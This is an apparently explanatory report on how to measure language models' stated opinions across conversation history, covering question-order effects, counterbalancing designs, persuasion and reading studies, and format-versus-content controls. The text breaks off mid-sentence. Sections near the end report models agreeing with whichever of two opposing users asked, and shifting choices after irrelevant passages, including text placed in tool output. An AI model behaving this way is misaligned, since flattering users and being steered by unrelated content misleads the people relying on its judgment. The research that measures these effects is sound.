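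The prediction came from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum physics. The model represents a person's opinion as a vector. Answering a question projects that vector onto the chosen answer, so the opinion has already changed when the next question is asked. According to Inside Science, Wang does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. The model predicts the equality only if nothing but the first answer changes the context for the second. A poll about two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, did not meet that condition because the interviewer explained each man's case before asking about him. In that poll, $q$ was 0.15, far too large to be chance.

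The equality does not identify the process behind the answers, because a much simpler process than the quantum one also satisfies it. The quantum account has another problem. Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that people who get the same question twice usually repeat their answer, even with another question in between. Their paper shows that standard quantum theory can account for either this repetition or order effects, but not both together.

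### How copying can produce an order effect

Suppose a model answers the first question as it would in a fresh context. On the second question, it repeats its first answer with probability $r$, and otherwise answers as it would in a fresh context. For a "yes" to B in second place, this gives

$$P(B \text{ yes, asked second}) = r\,P(A \text{ yes}) + (1-r)\,P(B \text{ yes})$$

and the same formula with A and B exchanged gives A in second place. Take $r = 0.3$, with fresh-context probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B:

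- B asked second: $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.49$, up from 0.40.
- A asked second: $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.61$, down from 0.70.

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 12, much as it did for Clinton and Gore. The answers can disagree only when the model doesn't copy, which happens 70% of the time. Two independent answers would disagree with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$, so the overall probability of disagreement is $0.7 \times 0.54 = 0.378$, whichever question comes first. The order-sensitivity score is 0.18, and $q$ is exactly 0.

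Copying alone can therefore produce order effects and still satisfy the equality. Kang proves this for every pair of starting probabilities, so an evaluator who finds $q = 0$ can't conclude that a language model revised its opinion rather than just copying.

However, copying does not explain people's answers well. It can only bring two answers closer together, but the gap between Gingrich and Dole widened while $q$ stayed at −0.003. Copying also predicts that order effects grow in proportion to the gap between the first-place answers. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues checked this across their surveys and found a correlation of only 0.04.

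The equality does fail if the model is more likely to copy some answers than others. Suppose it repeats a "yes" 50% of the time and a "no" 10% of the time. With the same starting probabilities, the two answers differ in 31.8% of sessions when A comes first and in 43.8% when B does, so $q = -0.12$. So a preference for repeating "yes" can be enough to make $q$ nonzero.

In real models, giving one answer to the first question can also make the same answer to the second less likely. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open models with pairs of yes/no questions about 120 foods, animals, activities and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation, once as "yes" and once as "no", and compared the second answers. The two conversations differed only in that one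 token, so any difference in the second answers must have come from the first answer and not from merely having read the first question.

The sign of the effect varied with the pair of questions. Within each model, the effect depended largely on one direction in the network's internal activity, a pattern that the first answer leaves behind and that later computation uses. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect. But the same pattern could make "yes" more likely on one question and less likely on another. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, strengthening the "yes" pattern pushed the second answer toward "no" for 96% of questions, and changing the system prompt alone reversed how the network used the pattern, so a single copying rate $r$ is too simple for a model like this.

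### Testing the equality on a language model

Kang happened to choose the same model, which has 4 billion parameters, for a pilot test of the equality. It covered 18 pairs of questions: ten from old opinion polls, three with the names changed to check for memorized results, and five new ones. For each pair, Kang

1. asked the first question and read off the token probabilities of the two permitted answers;
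2. wrote each possible answer into the history in turn, and read off the probabilities for the second question after each;
3. weighted the two branches by the probability of the first answer;
4. repeated everything with the questions in the opposite order.

This gives all four answer pairs without sampling, including histories the model itself would almost never produce. For the 13 pairs with survey options, the model had to answer "A" or "B", and Kang ran each pair with the letters assigned to the options both ways.

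At face value, 13 of the 18 pairs violated the equality, but nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Kang calls a pair *saturated* if, in more than half of the measurements, one answer has a probability above 99%. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated. For eight pairs, Kang could also tell the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, and seven of those were also saturated.

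When answers are this fixed, we learn very little from $q$. If every answer is certain, the two answers either always match or always differ in each order, so $q$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. For one pair of questions, $q$ went from −0.01 to −1.00 when the model took on the role of a respondent. In a human survey, a $q$ of −1.00 would mean that everyone gave matching answers in one order and nobody did in the other. In the model, it takes only a few near-certain answers flipping.

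The assignment of letters also affected the results. For a pair from 1997, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other. Their average, +0.18, is small only because the two values have opposite signs. In four of the 13 pairs, the conclusion about whether the equality held depended on the letters.

Another pair of questions had large order effects and $q$ near 0, as in the Clinton–Gore poll, but here the equality held automatically because the model always gave both questions the same answer, whichever came first. When question B came first, it always answered "no" to both. When A came first, it answered "yes" to both with a probability of 0.39 and "no" to both otherwise. The 0.39 is an average of two very different results, about 0.68 with one assignment of letters and 0.09 with the other.

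Kang concludes that token probabilities should not count as a survey distribution until the evaluator has checked that they are spread out enough. In a poll, 60% "yes" means that 60 people in 100 said yes. A probability of 0.6 from one model describes repeated answers from a single respondent under one prompt, and a probability of 0.995 mostly indicates which answer that respondent gives. Drawing a thousand samples would reproduce the 0.995 without adding any respondents. In Kang's spot checks, sampled answers matched the token probabilities, so the problem wasn't that the probabilities were misread. Using different personas or models would add variety, but someone would then have to decide what population the mixture represents.

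Near-certain answers also hide order effects. Armstrong measures changes in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A history that lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 2 takes a probability of 0.73 down to 0.27, but takes 0.993 only down to 0.953. An evaluator who counts answers would see a reversal in the first case and almost no change in the second. If a near-deterministic model gives the same answers in both orders, order may still be affecting its log-odds, but not enough to change the answers.

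The pilot can't show how common saturation is, since it tested one small model with one way of asking. Kang offers several possible causes, including training that rewards committed answers, a preference for certain letters, and real, strong preferences about the questions.

### Reordering a whole questionnaire

A questionnaire with dozens of items has too many possible orders to compare them all, so researchers usually pick a few types. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models a 120-item Big Five test in running sessions and used three types of order: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits one item at a time.

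The personality profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable across the three item orders. Those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Research on people had found that item order has little effect on personality test results, so the GPT models looked more human in this respect.

Another experiment by Sandhan and colleagues suggests why the models differed. With their real history, the models chose the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", only two or three times in 120 items. When the researchers falsified the history so that every earlier answer was the middle option, the GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini and Llama chose it for every item. Gemini and Llama were also the two models most sensitive to question order, as one would expect if order affects a model's answers through its earlier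 ones. With four models, this is only suggestive, and all four are now old.

Grouping items by trait puts similar ones next to each other, the arrangement in which earlier verdicts most influenced later ones in experiments by Yao and colleagues. This could move a trait score in either direction. A model that repeats the meaning of its first answer will look more extreme on that trait, while one that repeats the same option will drift toward the midpoint, because some items are reverse-scored.

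### The order of the answer options

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, one question per prompt. They asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times with the options reversed. All nine models chose the original first option more often when it was moved to the end. The increase ranged from 5% to over 2,000%, with the largest in Llama 3.1 8B. Kang cites a later version of the study, which found this *recency* effect in almost all of the 18 models tested.

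According to the paper's description, the numbers attached to the options stayed in place when the options were reversed, but in its example the numbers move with the options. If the numbers stayed in place, a preference for a particular number could explain part of the effect.

Option order affects people's answers too, but the direction depends on whether they hear or read the question. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) found mostly recency effects, in which people favor the option they hear last, across 548 telephone experiments. In written surveys, people tend to favor options near the top. Language models' World Values Survey results look more like the telephone results, even though the models read text. An earlier test of nine older models, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen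 and colleagues, 2023), found that no model followed the human pattern in all of the several response biases it compared.

The effect can be large enough to hide a difference in opinion. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale shifted the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suspect the shift was this large partly because the model they used, Phi-3-mini, is small.

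Since this happens with one question per prompt, fresh contexts don't prevent it. A running session may even make it less visible. Sandhan and colleagues gave their test with the options in original, reversed and scrambled order, and counted how many items got the same score all three times:

| Model | Fresh contexts | Running session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45% | 91% |
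| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54% | 67% |

Agreement rose in all seven models, which Sandhan and colleagues attribute to in-context learning. That is probably right, but a model that started giving the same answer to every item would also show perfect agreement.

### How to balance the orders

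*Counterbalancing* means using each order equally often. Pollsters do this routinely, and CBS News says that rotating questions about candidates is the safest way to limit order effects.

With two questions, half the sessions use the order AB and half use BA. This gives answers to each question in first and second place, from which an evaluator can calculate both order effects and $q$. Averaging the two orders does not recover the fresh-context answers. In the copying example, A averages 0.655 and B averages 0.445, a gap of 21 points instead of 30. An evaluator who wants the fresh-context stance should use only the first-place answers, because the first trial of a session has a fresh context. The average measures what the model says when, in half the sessions, it has just answered the other question.

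An average over both question orders can also be close to the human result when neither order's result is. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models and 843 Americans about an affordable-housing project at two distances from home, 2 miles and an eighth of a mile. Among people, moving the project closer reduced homeowners' support by 0.29 points more than renters', on a four-point scale. Qwen 2.5 14B, playing such respondents, came closest of the models, with a difference of 0.24. But that difference changed by 0.37 points depending on whether the near or the far site came first. With sessions split evenly between the orders, it was about 0.06 in one and 0.43 in the other. The results for each order therefore belong in the report alongside the average.

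The same goes for options and labels. Two question orders and two option orders make four conditions, with equal numbers of sessions in each. Kang's 1997 pair shows that an average across balanced conditions can hide two opposite results.

**Four questions.** There are 24 possible orders. A *balanced Latin square* uses only four of them:

| Session type | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
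| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every question appears once in every position and comes immediately after every other question exactly once. Each pair also appears in both orders equally often, because type 3 is type 1 backwards and type 4 is type 2 backwards. An ordinary Latin square guarantees only that each question appears once in every position. If all four sessions kept the cycle A, B, C, D but started at different points, B would immediately follow A in three of them and never immediately follow C.

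An evaluator can use this design to estimate the average effects of position and of the preceding question, provided that the two effects simply add up. It can't show whether they interact. A comes immediately before B only at the start of a session, so the evaluator can't tell whether A would affect B the same way later on. Four orders also can't separate the influence of the preceding question from that of the whole history. Latin squares were designed for experiments where participants are scarce, but with a language model an evaluator can often run all 24 orders. The square is more useful for six questions, which have 720 orders. Its first row is 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4, and each later row adds 1 to every number, with 6 going back to 1. An odd number of questions generally needs two squares.

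With a long list, such as 40 questions, each session should get its own random order. Shuffling the list once and reusing the result in every session, a common shortcut, only replaces one fixed order with another. With a new shuffle for each session, every question is equally likely to appear in any position, and it comes before any other given question in half of the sessions on average. The average answer then estimates the average over all possible orders. The data can also show a general trend with position or a general effect of the previous answer, like the contrast that Li and Ding found with 200 random orders.

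Randomizing the order is a poor way to detect the effect of one particular question on another. In a list of 40, question B comes immediately after question A in only one session out of 40, so even 200 sessions would provide about five examples. An evaluator who suspects that a specific pair interacts, such as two questions on the same tax, would do better to test that pair separately in both orders. Random orders also don't match any questionnaire that people filled in, so to compare the model's answers with human answers collected in a fixed order, the evaluator has to use that same order. The random orders can then show how much the result depends on it.

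## When the content of a session changes the stance

Some sessions contain material relevant to the question, such as an argument, a book or an essay the model just wrote. If a model reads a case for gun rights and then stops supporting gun control, that looks much more like a change of position than a new way of using a rating scale. But the answer might have changed without the argument, so these experiments need comparison sessions that don't contain one.

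### Arguments and books

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the same question again. There were four kinds of task:

- *Debate*: two models from different families argue opposite sides of a moral dilemma, or argue over whether to answer a borderline request.
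- *Persuasion*: one model spends ten rounds trying to change the other's answer with an assigned technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.
- *Reading*: the model summarises up to 80,000 words of a political work, such as Karl Marx's *Capital* or Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*.
- *Research*: the model looks up one of these works on the web and writes a report.

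The researchers measured the stated position as a choice between two opposing statements. They also gave the model a situation in which it had to act. After a debate, for example, it might say what it would do as a city official. After reading, it might play a border officer and use software tools to approve or deny an applicant. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two statements the action fitted. The table shows how often the second result differed from the first, with the stated position before the slash and the action after it:

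| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
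| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

The persuasion column covers the sessions in which the persuading model supplied facts. Supplying facts was the most effective of the five techniques on GPT-5, but the other four still changed 61% to 66% of its stated positions. Some totals in the table don't match the averages of the appendix's rates for individual books. For reading, the appendix rates average 10.4% for GPT-5's stated positions, compared with 13.5% in the table, and 32.5% for Grok 4's actions, compared with 23.3% in the table.

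After the models read a book, their stated positions moved toward its politics. Conservative books had more effect. Grok changed 34% of its stated positions after the average conservative book and 20% after the average progressive one, while Claude changed 27% and 9%. Geng and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' progressive starting positions, which left more room to move in the conservative direction.

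AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, opens by saying that Grok changed more than a quarter of its answers after being "trained on" conservative philosophy. But Grok was only given the books in its context, and the figure, 27.2%, is an average across seven conservative and seven progressive works.

Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions mostly in the early rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. In the reading task, Geng and colleagues compared excerpts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from four books. Longer excerpts from the two conservative books generally changed more answers. With the two progressive books, answers changed early or not at all.

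### How often would the answers have changed anyway?

Geng and colleagues never repeated the question after a neutral text, such as a cookery book or a debate on another subject. Their shift rates therefore can't exclude chance. If a model chooses one of the two statements with probability $p$ every time, two of its answers will differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

That is 48% at $p = 0.6$ and about 10% at $p = 0.95$. The rates also don't rule out a general effect of a long conversation, like the one Temkit found when 50 factual questions made Llama 3.2 approve more code.

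The choice of questions makes chance a bigger problem in the debates. The researchers picked dilemmas and requests on which the two models had taken opposite sides, and some of these disagreements were probably due to chance. If the answers used to pick the questions also served as the baseline, a model that had given an unusual answer would tend to return to its usual one the second time, whatever it had read in between.

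The study's other measure, a rating from 0 to 100, has a similar bias. A shift counts as positive when the second rating moves from the first toward the other side of the midpoint. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 40 or 60 each time. Whichever it answers first, its second answer averages 50, which counts as a shift of +10. The average shift is therefore 10 points although nothing has changed. GPT-OSS-120B had average shifts of 9 to 13 points. GPT-5's were 27 to 36 points, which are harder to explain this way.

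AIhub cites p-values below 0.05 as evidence that the shifts are not noise. But the tests in the paper's main text compare models with one another and persuasion techniques with one another. They can show that one model's answers changed more often than another's, but they don't compare a model's answers after persuasion with its answers after neutral text.

The results for individual books partly make up for the missing control. GPT-5 changed its answer to only one of the 51 political questions after reading Burke, one after John Rawls and one after Amartya Sen. So for GPT-5, having a long text in context and answering a second time can't account for many changes. Most of the 16 answers that changed after *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, probably changed because of its content. Grok changed at least seven answers after every book and 26 after the two most effective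 ones.

These minimums are an imperfect substitute for a neutral text, because a progressive book could keep a progressive model's answers from varying as they otherwise would. The debates have no such minimum. GPT-OSS-120B changed 22.8% to 24.4% of its stated positions in debate and under each of the five persuasion techniques. It may change its position at about the same rate whatever the argument, or many of the changes may be due to chance.

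The closest thing to a control is a test in which Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, using ten questions and three conservative books. With the 200 most relevant sentences missing, Grok still changed 90% of its answers. The researchers conclude that a book's general framing matters more than its specific information. However, Grok also changed 77% of its answers when given only the ten most relevant sentences, and 90% when given only the top 50, so either part of the book was nearly enough on its own. These rates are also far higher than on the full set of 51 questions, so the ten questions can't have been typical.

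The gap between words and actions is hard to interpret for the same reason. Gemini changed twice as many actions as stated positions after reading, and AIhub warns that an agent can deny any change in its position while making different choices. But Gemini changed 23% to 33% of its actions after each of the 14 books, regardless of the book's politics, as we would expect if its actions varied a lot from run to run. Grok's results are better evidence that reading can affect actions. It changed 59% to 70% of its actions after four of the conservative books, compared with 10% to 23% after the progressive ones, and its stated positions also moved most after conservative books.

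A model's actions are also only a rough guide to its position. In one example, the model plays a border officer and denies entry to an applicant with missing documents. The judge counts this as support for stricter immigration controls, but an officer who wanted looser rules might have done the same.

The paper doesn't specify whether the first answer was still in the history when the question was repeated. Its notation suggests that the history contained only the debate or the book. If the first answer was also there, a model that tends to repeat itself would have shown a smaller shift.

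### Passages that give no reason to change an answer

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, put a short neutral passage before a question and compared the model's choice with its choice when there was no passage. Each test had its own context, so the model never saw earlier test questions or answers.

In one experiment, five open-weight models read real Reddit posts and chose between two options in 15 situations about housing, energy or work. Each post favoured one option without adding any facts about the situation. Replacing a post with one that took the opposite view changed the probability of choosing an option by 56 percentage points for housing, 40 for energy and 28 for work.

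Comparing opinions with neutral posts on the same topics separates the effect of an opinion from the effect of reading about the subject. For housing and energy, opinions on each side moved the models further toward that side than neutral posts did. For work, a neutral post alone raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points. Compared with neutral posts, neither opinions for remote work nor opinions for the office had a clear effect. An evaluator who compared the opinions only with a no-passage baseline would have overestimated the effect of arguments for remote work and underestimated the effect of arguments for the office. The difference between the two opposing opinions doesn't depend on the baseline, so it avoids this problem.

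Another experiment covered 24 everyday decisions in organisations, such as whether to check something once more, and included newer commercial models. Without a passage, the eight models took the less cautious option 43% of the time on average. A passage about things going wrong lowered this by 25 percentage points, and one about things going well raised it by 25. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 50% to less than 1% after the negative passages. Claude Opus 4.7 moved by about 40 points in each direction. Reasoning before answering did not reduce the effect in the one model tested both with and without it. In its written reasoning, that model could describe the passage as weak evidence and still use it to justify the choice.

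Other people's bad experiences are a reason to be careful, which might justify some of these changes, but not those in the product experiment. There, the models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of packaging and appearance were irrelevant to this task, yet praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. If the models had been responding to the reviewers' opinions, praise and criticism should have had opposite effects, so apparently any mention of the product in a review was enough to make them more likely to choose it.

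Even passages about unrelated everyday activities made the five open-weight models more likely to accept false claims about wind energy. The effect was 14 points larger for false claims than for true ones, but the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims, so that figure had little room to rise. A changed answer after reading a text is therefore not enough to show that a model responded to the content. The evidence is stronger when texts that argue for opposite positions move the answer in opposite directions, as the Reddit posts did.

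### Essays that the model writes itself

In most of these experiments, someone else supplied the text, but a model's own text can also move its later ratings. Researchers disagree about why. The dispute began with a classic method from psychology, in which people agree to write in favour of a view they don't hold. They often come to like that view more, especially if they feel they chose to write it. One explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the belief.

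In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing an essay would change the stance GPT-4o expressed later in the same session. In each of 150 sessions, the model wrote an essay in favour of Vladimir Putin, an essay against him, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay. It rated Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on seven-point scales.

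Compared with the control essay, the favourable essay raised the combined rating by 2.16 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and the critical essay lowered it by 1.80. Because the comparison is with a control essay, the effect cannot come from simply writing an essay. The ratings being compared came from separate sessions, so GPT-4o had no earlier rating of Putin to repeat or depart from. However, it did answer four questions about him, and those answers could have influenced one another.

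It is misleading to call these effects large by the standards of research on people, as the researchers do, because Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of the answers. Repeated runs of one model tend to give much more similar answers than different people do, so the same difference in ratings produces a larger d. The difference in points is easier to interpret. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, when GPT-4o had an apparent choice of which essay to write, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after a critical one, and his effect on Russia two points higher. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt.

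A second study, with 900 sessions, tested whether choice matters. In half of them, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. These are the differences from the control essay, in standard deviations of all the ratings in the study:

| Essay | Ordered | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
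| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The apparent choice made the shifts about a third larger. Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the result may be a "context window effect", meaning that favourable text makes more favourable text likely. This would explain why GPT-4o shifted so much even when it had no choice, whereas people usually don't. But they argue that such an effect should be the same whether or not the model chose the essay. To check whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings did not reduce the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self.

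Cummins and colleagues rejected this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that the essay's attitude toward Putin affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. If so, having the essay in context is enough to move the model's rating, even if the model hasn't acted against a belief. They also pointed out that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers, and that these effects can be explained without a sense of self.

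In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), the original researchers, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, offered new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them. They also denied having treated the model as human, saying they had described a mimicry of dissonance and had stated that the results did not indicate sentience.

Whether authorship matters is therefore still in dispute. Even if an essay by someone else moves the ratings, the model's own essay could move them more. An evaluator could test this by putting the same essay into the history as the model's own work in some sessions and as the user's in others.

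The effect of choice is a separate question from the effect of authorship. The two conditions differed in wording as well as in whether they offered a choice. A sentence about being free to choose and about what would be useful may change later ratings for reasons unrelated to a self. The check on essay quality doesn't address this, because the sentence is still in the context when the model rates Putin. A better test would use several wordings of both the order and the choice.

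The undisputed part of the result matters more for measuring stance. GPT-4o rated Putin differently depending on the essay in its context, even though the researchers had told it to set the essay aside. This is a change of stance within the session, but it is not evidence that the model would rate him differently in a new session.

### Measuring stance after every turn

Measuring stance only before and after a conversation misses how it moved in between. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. After each turn, the model rated six items about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5, with the whole conversation in view. For free college tuition, the items included "I support tuition-free public college" and its opposite.

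The researchers looked for *attractor states*, patterns of behaviour that a model's conversations settle into whatever the topic. They turned each message into a vector representing its content and style. When two copies of the same model talked to each other, their last messages ended up in a region typical of that model. When two different models talked, their last messages were on average 24% closer together than the last messages each produced with a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano most.

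In discussions without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support. Grok 4.1 stayed supportive, Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint, and the models did not generally become more extreme. In debates between different models, one model was told that it believed in the proposal and the other that it opposed it. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift toward neutral from either side, and GPT sometimes switched from opposing the proposal to supporting it. Grok kept its strong support, but its messages became more like its partner's even as their stances stayed apart, so a model can pick up its partner's style without adopting its position.

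The drift toward neutral in the debates is weak evidence that models persuaded each other. The instructions assigned the starting positions, so a model may have played its role less strongly as the conversation went on. The discussions also became more agreeable over time, with less rebuttal and more praise. The questionnaire contains equal numbers of items for and against each proposal, so a model that began to agree with everything would get a neutral score.

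It also matters whether the questionnaire answers stayed in the conversation history. Ko and Geiping say the model answered under the same conditions in which it wrote its messages, which suggests they left the answers out, but they don't say so directly. If the answers did stay, a model would have had more than 100 of its own earlier ratings in its context by the last turn, and a steady stance might only show that it was repeating them.

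Another way to avoid this problem is to have a second model judge the transcript afterwards, as Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues did in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026). They tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user for five turns. In half the conversations, the user kept asking for the model's opinion and pressed harder each time. In the other half, the user debated the topic and never asked for an opinion. Depending on the conversation, the user supported the claim, opposed it or was undecided.

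The judge's questions never entered the conversation, but when the user kept asking for an opinion, those requests and the model's replies stayed in the history. The measurement was therefore only partly separate from the session.

The judge labelled the model's answer at every turn in 289 conversations, and only 31.5% of them kept the same label throughout. In some of the others, the label must have changed only because the judge was inconsistent. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, 92% of its labels stayed the same. At that level of consistency, roughly a fifth of conversations would show a change within five turns even if the model's position never moved, far fewer than the 68.5% in which the label changed.

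Most changes in stance were from neutral to one of the two sides, usually the user's. When the user had a position and asked for the model's, the share of models taking the user's side rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the last. When the user argued without asking, it rose from 41% to 78%.

Some of these changes had little to do with arguments. When an undecided user kept asking for an opinion, 96% of the models' answers took a side by the fourth turn, probably because the question was repeated. A newly stated position does not necessarily mean that a model's stance has changed, and the same is true when a model answers a prompt it first declined.

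A stricter test used 200 cases in which a model had taken a side while talking with a user who argued for neither. A new user, played by another model, then argued for the opposite side. The first model switched sides in 71% of cases when Claude Opus 4.6 played the new user, and in about 59% when two weaker models did. All three had the same number of turns, so the difference suggests that the quality of the arguments matters. But some of the reversals would have happened without an opponent, since the final verdicts matched in only 79% of 148 conversations that Nogueira and colleagues ran twice with identical settings.

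On 50% of topics, the median model ended up agreeing with both the user who supported the claim and the user who opposed it when they asked for its opinion. When the users argued, this rose to 79%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did it on only 5% and 8% of topics, so models don't have to behave this way.

Agreement with both users could mean that each set of one-sided arguments persuaded the model, or that the model deferred to each user. These conversations don't show which, because the user who made the arguments also held the position. In the experiment on everyday decisions, Zheng and colleagues moved their passages from the user's message into the output of a software tool. Four of the five models tested still shifted in the direction of the passage, so content can change a model's choice even when it doesn't come from the user.

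## How to separate a change of stance from adaptation to the format

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it agrees that the city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The model agrees in 40% of fresh contexts, but in 63% of runs where the question comes at the end of a session about traffic. The session contained both material on the subject and a run of questions with one-word answers, and either could have raised the figure. To tell which did, the evaluator has to vary the content and the format of the history separately, then check whether the shift also appears when the last question takes another form.

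### What each control predicts

The predictions in this table are for pure cases, in which only one of the two explanations is true:

| Control | If the model adapted to the format | If the content changed its stance |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the earlier trials with filler in the same format | The shift remains | The shift disappears |
| Give the same content in another format | The shift disappears | The shift remains |
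| Reverse the wording of the last question, or swap its answer labels | The model keeps giving the same label, so its apparent position reverses | The model changes its label and keeps its position |
| Remove or replace the model's earlier answers | The shift shrinks | The shift remains, unless the model's own arguments caused it |
| Ask the last question in free text, or have the model act on it | The new measure shows no shift | The new measure shifts in the same direction |
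| Start a new conversation and ask again | The shift disappears | The shift disappears |

Resetting the session can't separate a change of stance from adaptation to the format, because it removes the format and content of the earlier exchanges together. It can only show whether the history mattered, as in the *When AI Takes the Couch* sessions that were reset before every question.

"Content" in the table includes anything the earlier items reveal, including which test the model is taking. A shift that persists when the format changes could therefore occur because the model recognized the test, not because an argument changed its stance. Filler in the same format also contains verdicts, so it should have equal numbers of "agree" and "disagree" answers. Otherwise, the evaluator may measure the effect of a one-sided run of answers.

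### A worked example

In this invented example, the evaluator uses four histories of equal length. Two consist of ten statements that the model has marked "agree" or "disagree", either about traffic or about gardening. The other two present the same points as an article. The same question about charging drivers follows every history, and these are the shares of runs in which the model agrees:

| Content of the history | Another format (article) | Same format (trials) |
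|---|---|---|
| Neutral (gardening) | 42% | 52% |
| Topical (traffic) | 50% | 63% |

With the fresh-context figure of 40%, the 23-point shift divides into four parts:

- Any history at all: 42 − 40 = 2 points.
- Format: 52 − 42 = 10 points.
- Content: 50 − 42 = 8 points.
- Interaction between format and content: 63 − 42 − 10 − 8 = 3 points.

The traffic material adds 8 points as an article but 11 points as a set of trials (63 − 52). The 3-point difference is the interaction between content and format, and it can't be attributed to either alone. The evaluator can report the effect of content as 8 to 11 points, or split the interaction equally, which gives 9.5 points to content and 11.5 to format. An evaluator who had compared only the fresh context with the full session would have reported a 23-point change of stance.

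The format and the content can also shift agreement in opposite directions. If the format had raised agreement by 10 points while the content lowered it by 10, the session would have appeared to have almost no effect.

This calculation is valid only if the gardening material has no bearing on the question, the article makes the same points as the trials, and the model answers the last question equally often in all conditions. Even with the same points, an article can link them into an argument, which would make it more persuasive than ten separate statements. The article also arrives as one message, whereas the trials are ten exchanges, so the 10-point format effect includes any effect of taking turns.

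The analyst also has to choose whether to add effects in percentage points or in log-odds. In this example the choice makes no difference, because both methods predict about 60% for the full session if there is no interaction. They disagree near 0% or 100%. If the neutral article gave 90%, and format and content each raised that to 95%, adding points would predict 100% for both together, while adding log-odds would predict 97.6%. An observed 97.6% would then count as a small negative interaction in percentage points but as no interaction in log-odds.

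Sampling error matters most for the smallest part, the 3-point interaction. With 200 independent sessions per history, its 95% interval would run from about −11 to 17 points. The interval for the 10 points due to format would run from about 0 to 20.

### Reversing the wording and swapping the labels

Reversed wording shows how much of a shift is only a greater readiness to say "agree". Let $\Delta_F$ be the change in agreement with the original statement and $\Delta_R$ the change in agreement with a reversed version, such as "The city should let drivers enter the centre free of charge". Then

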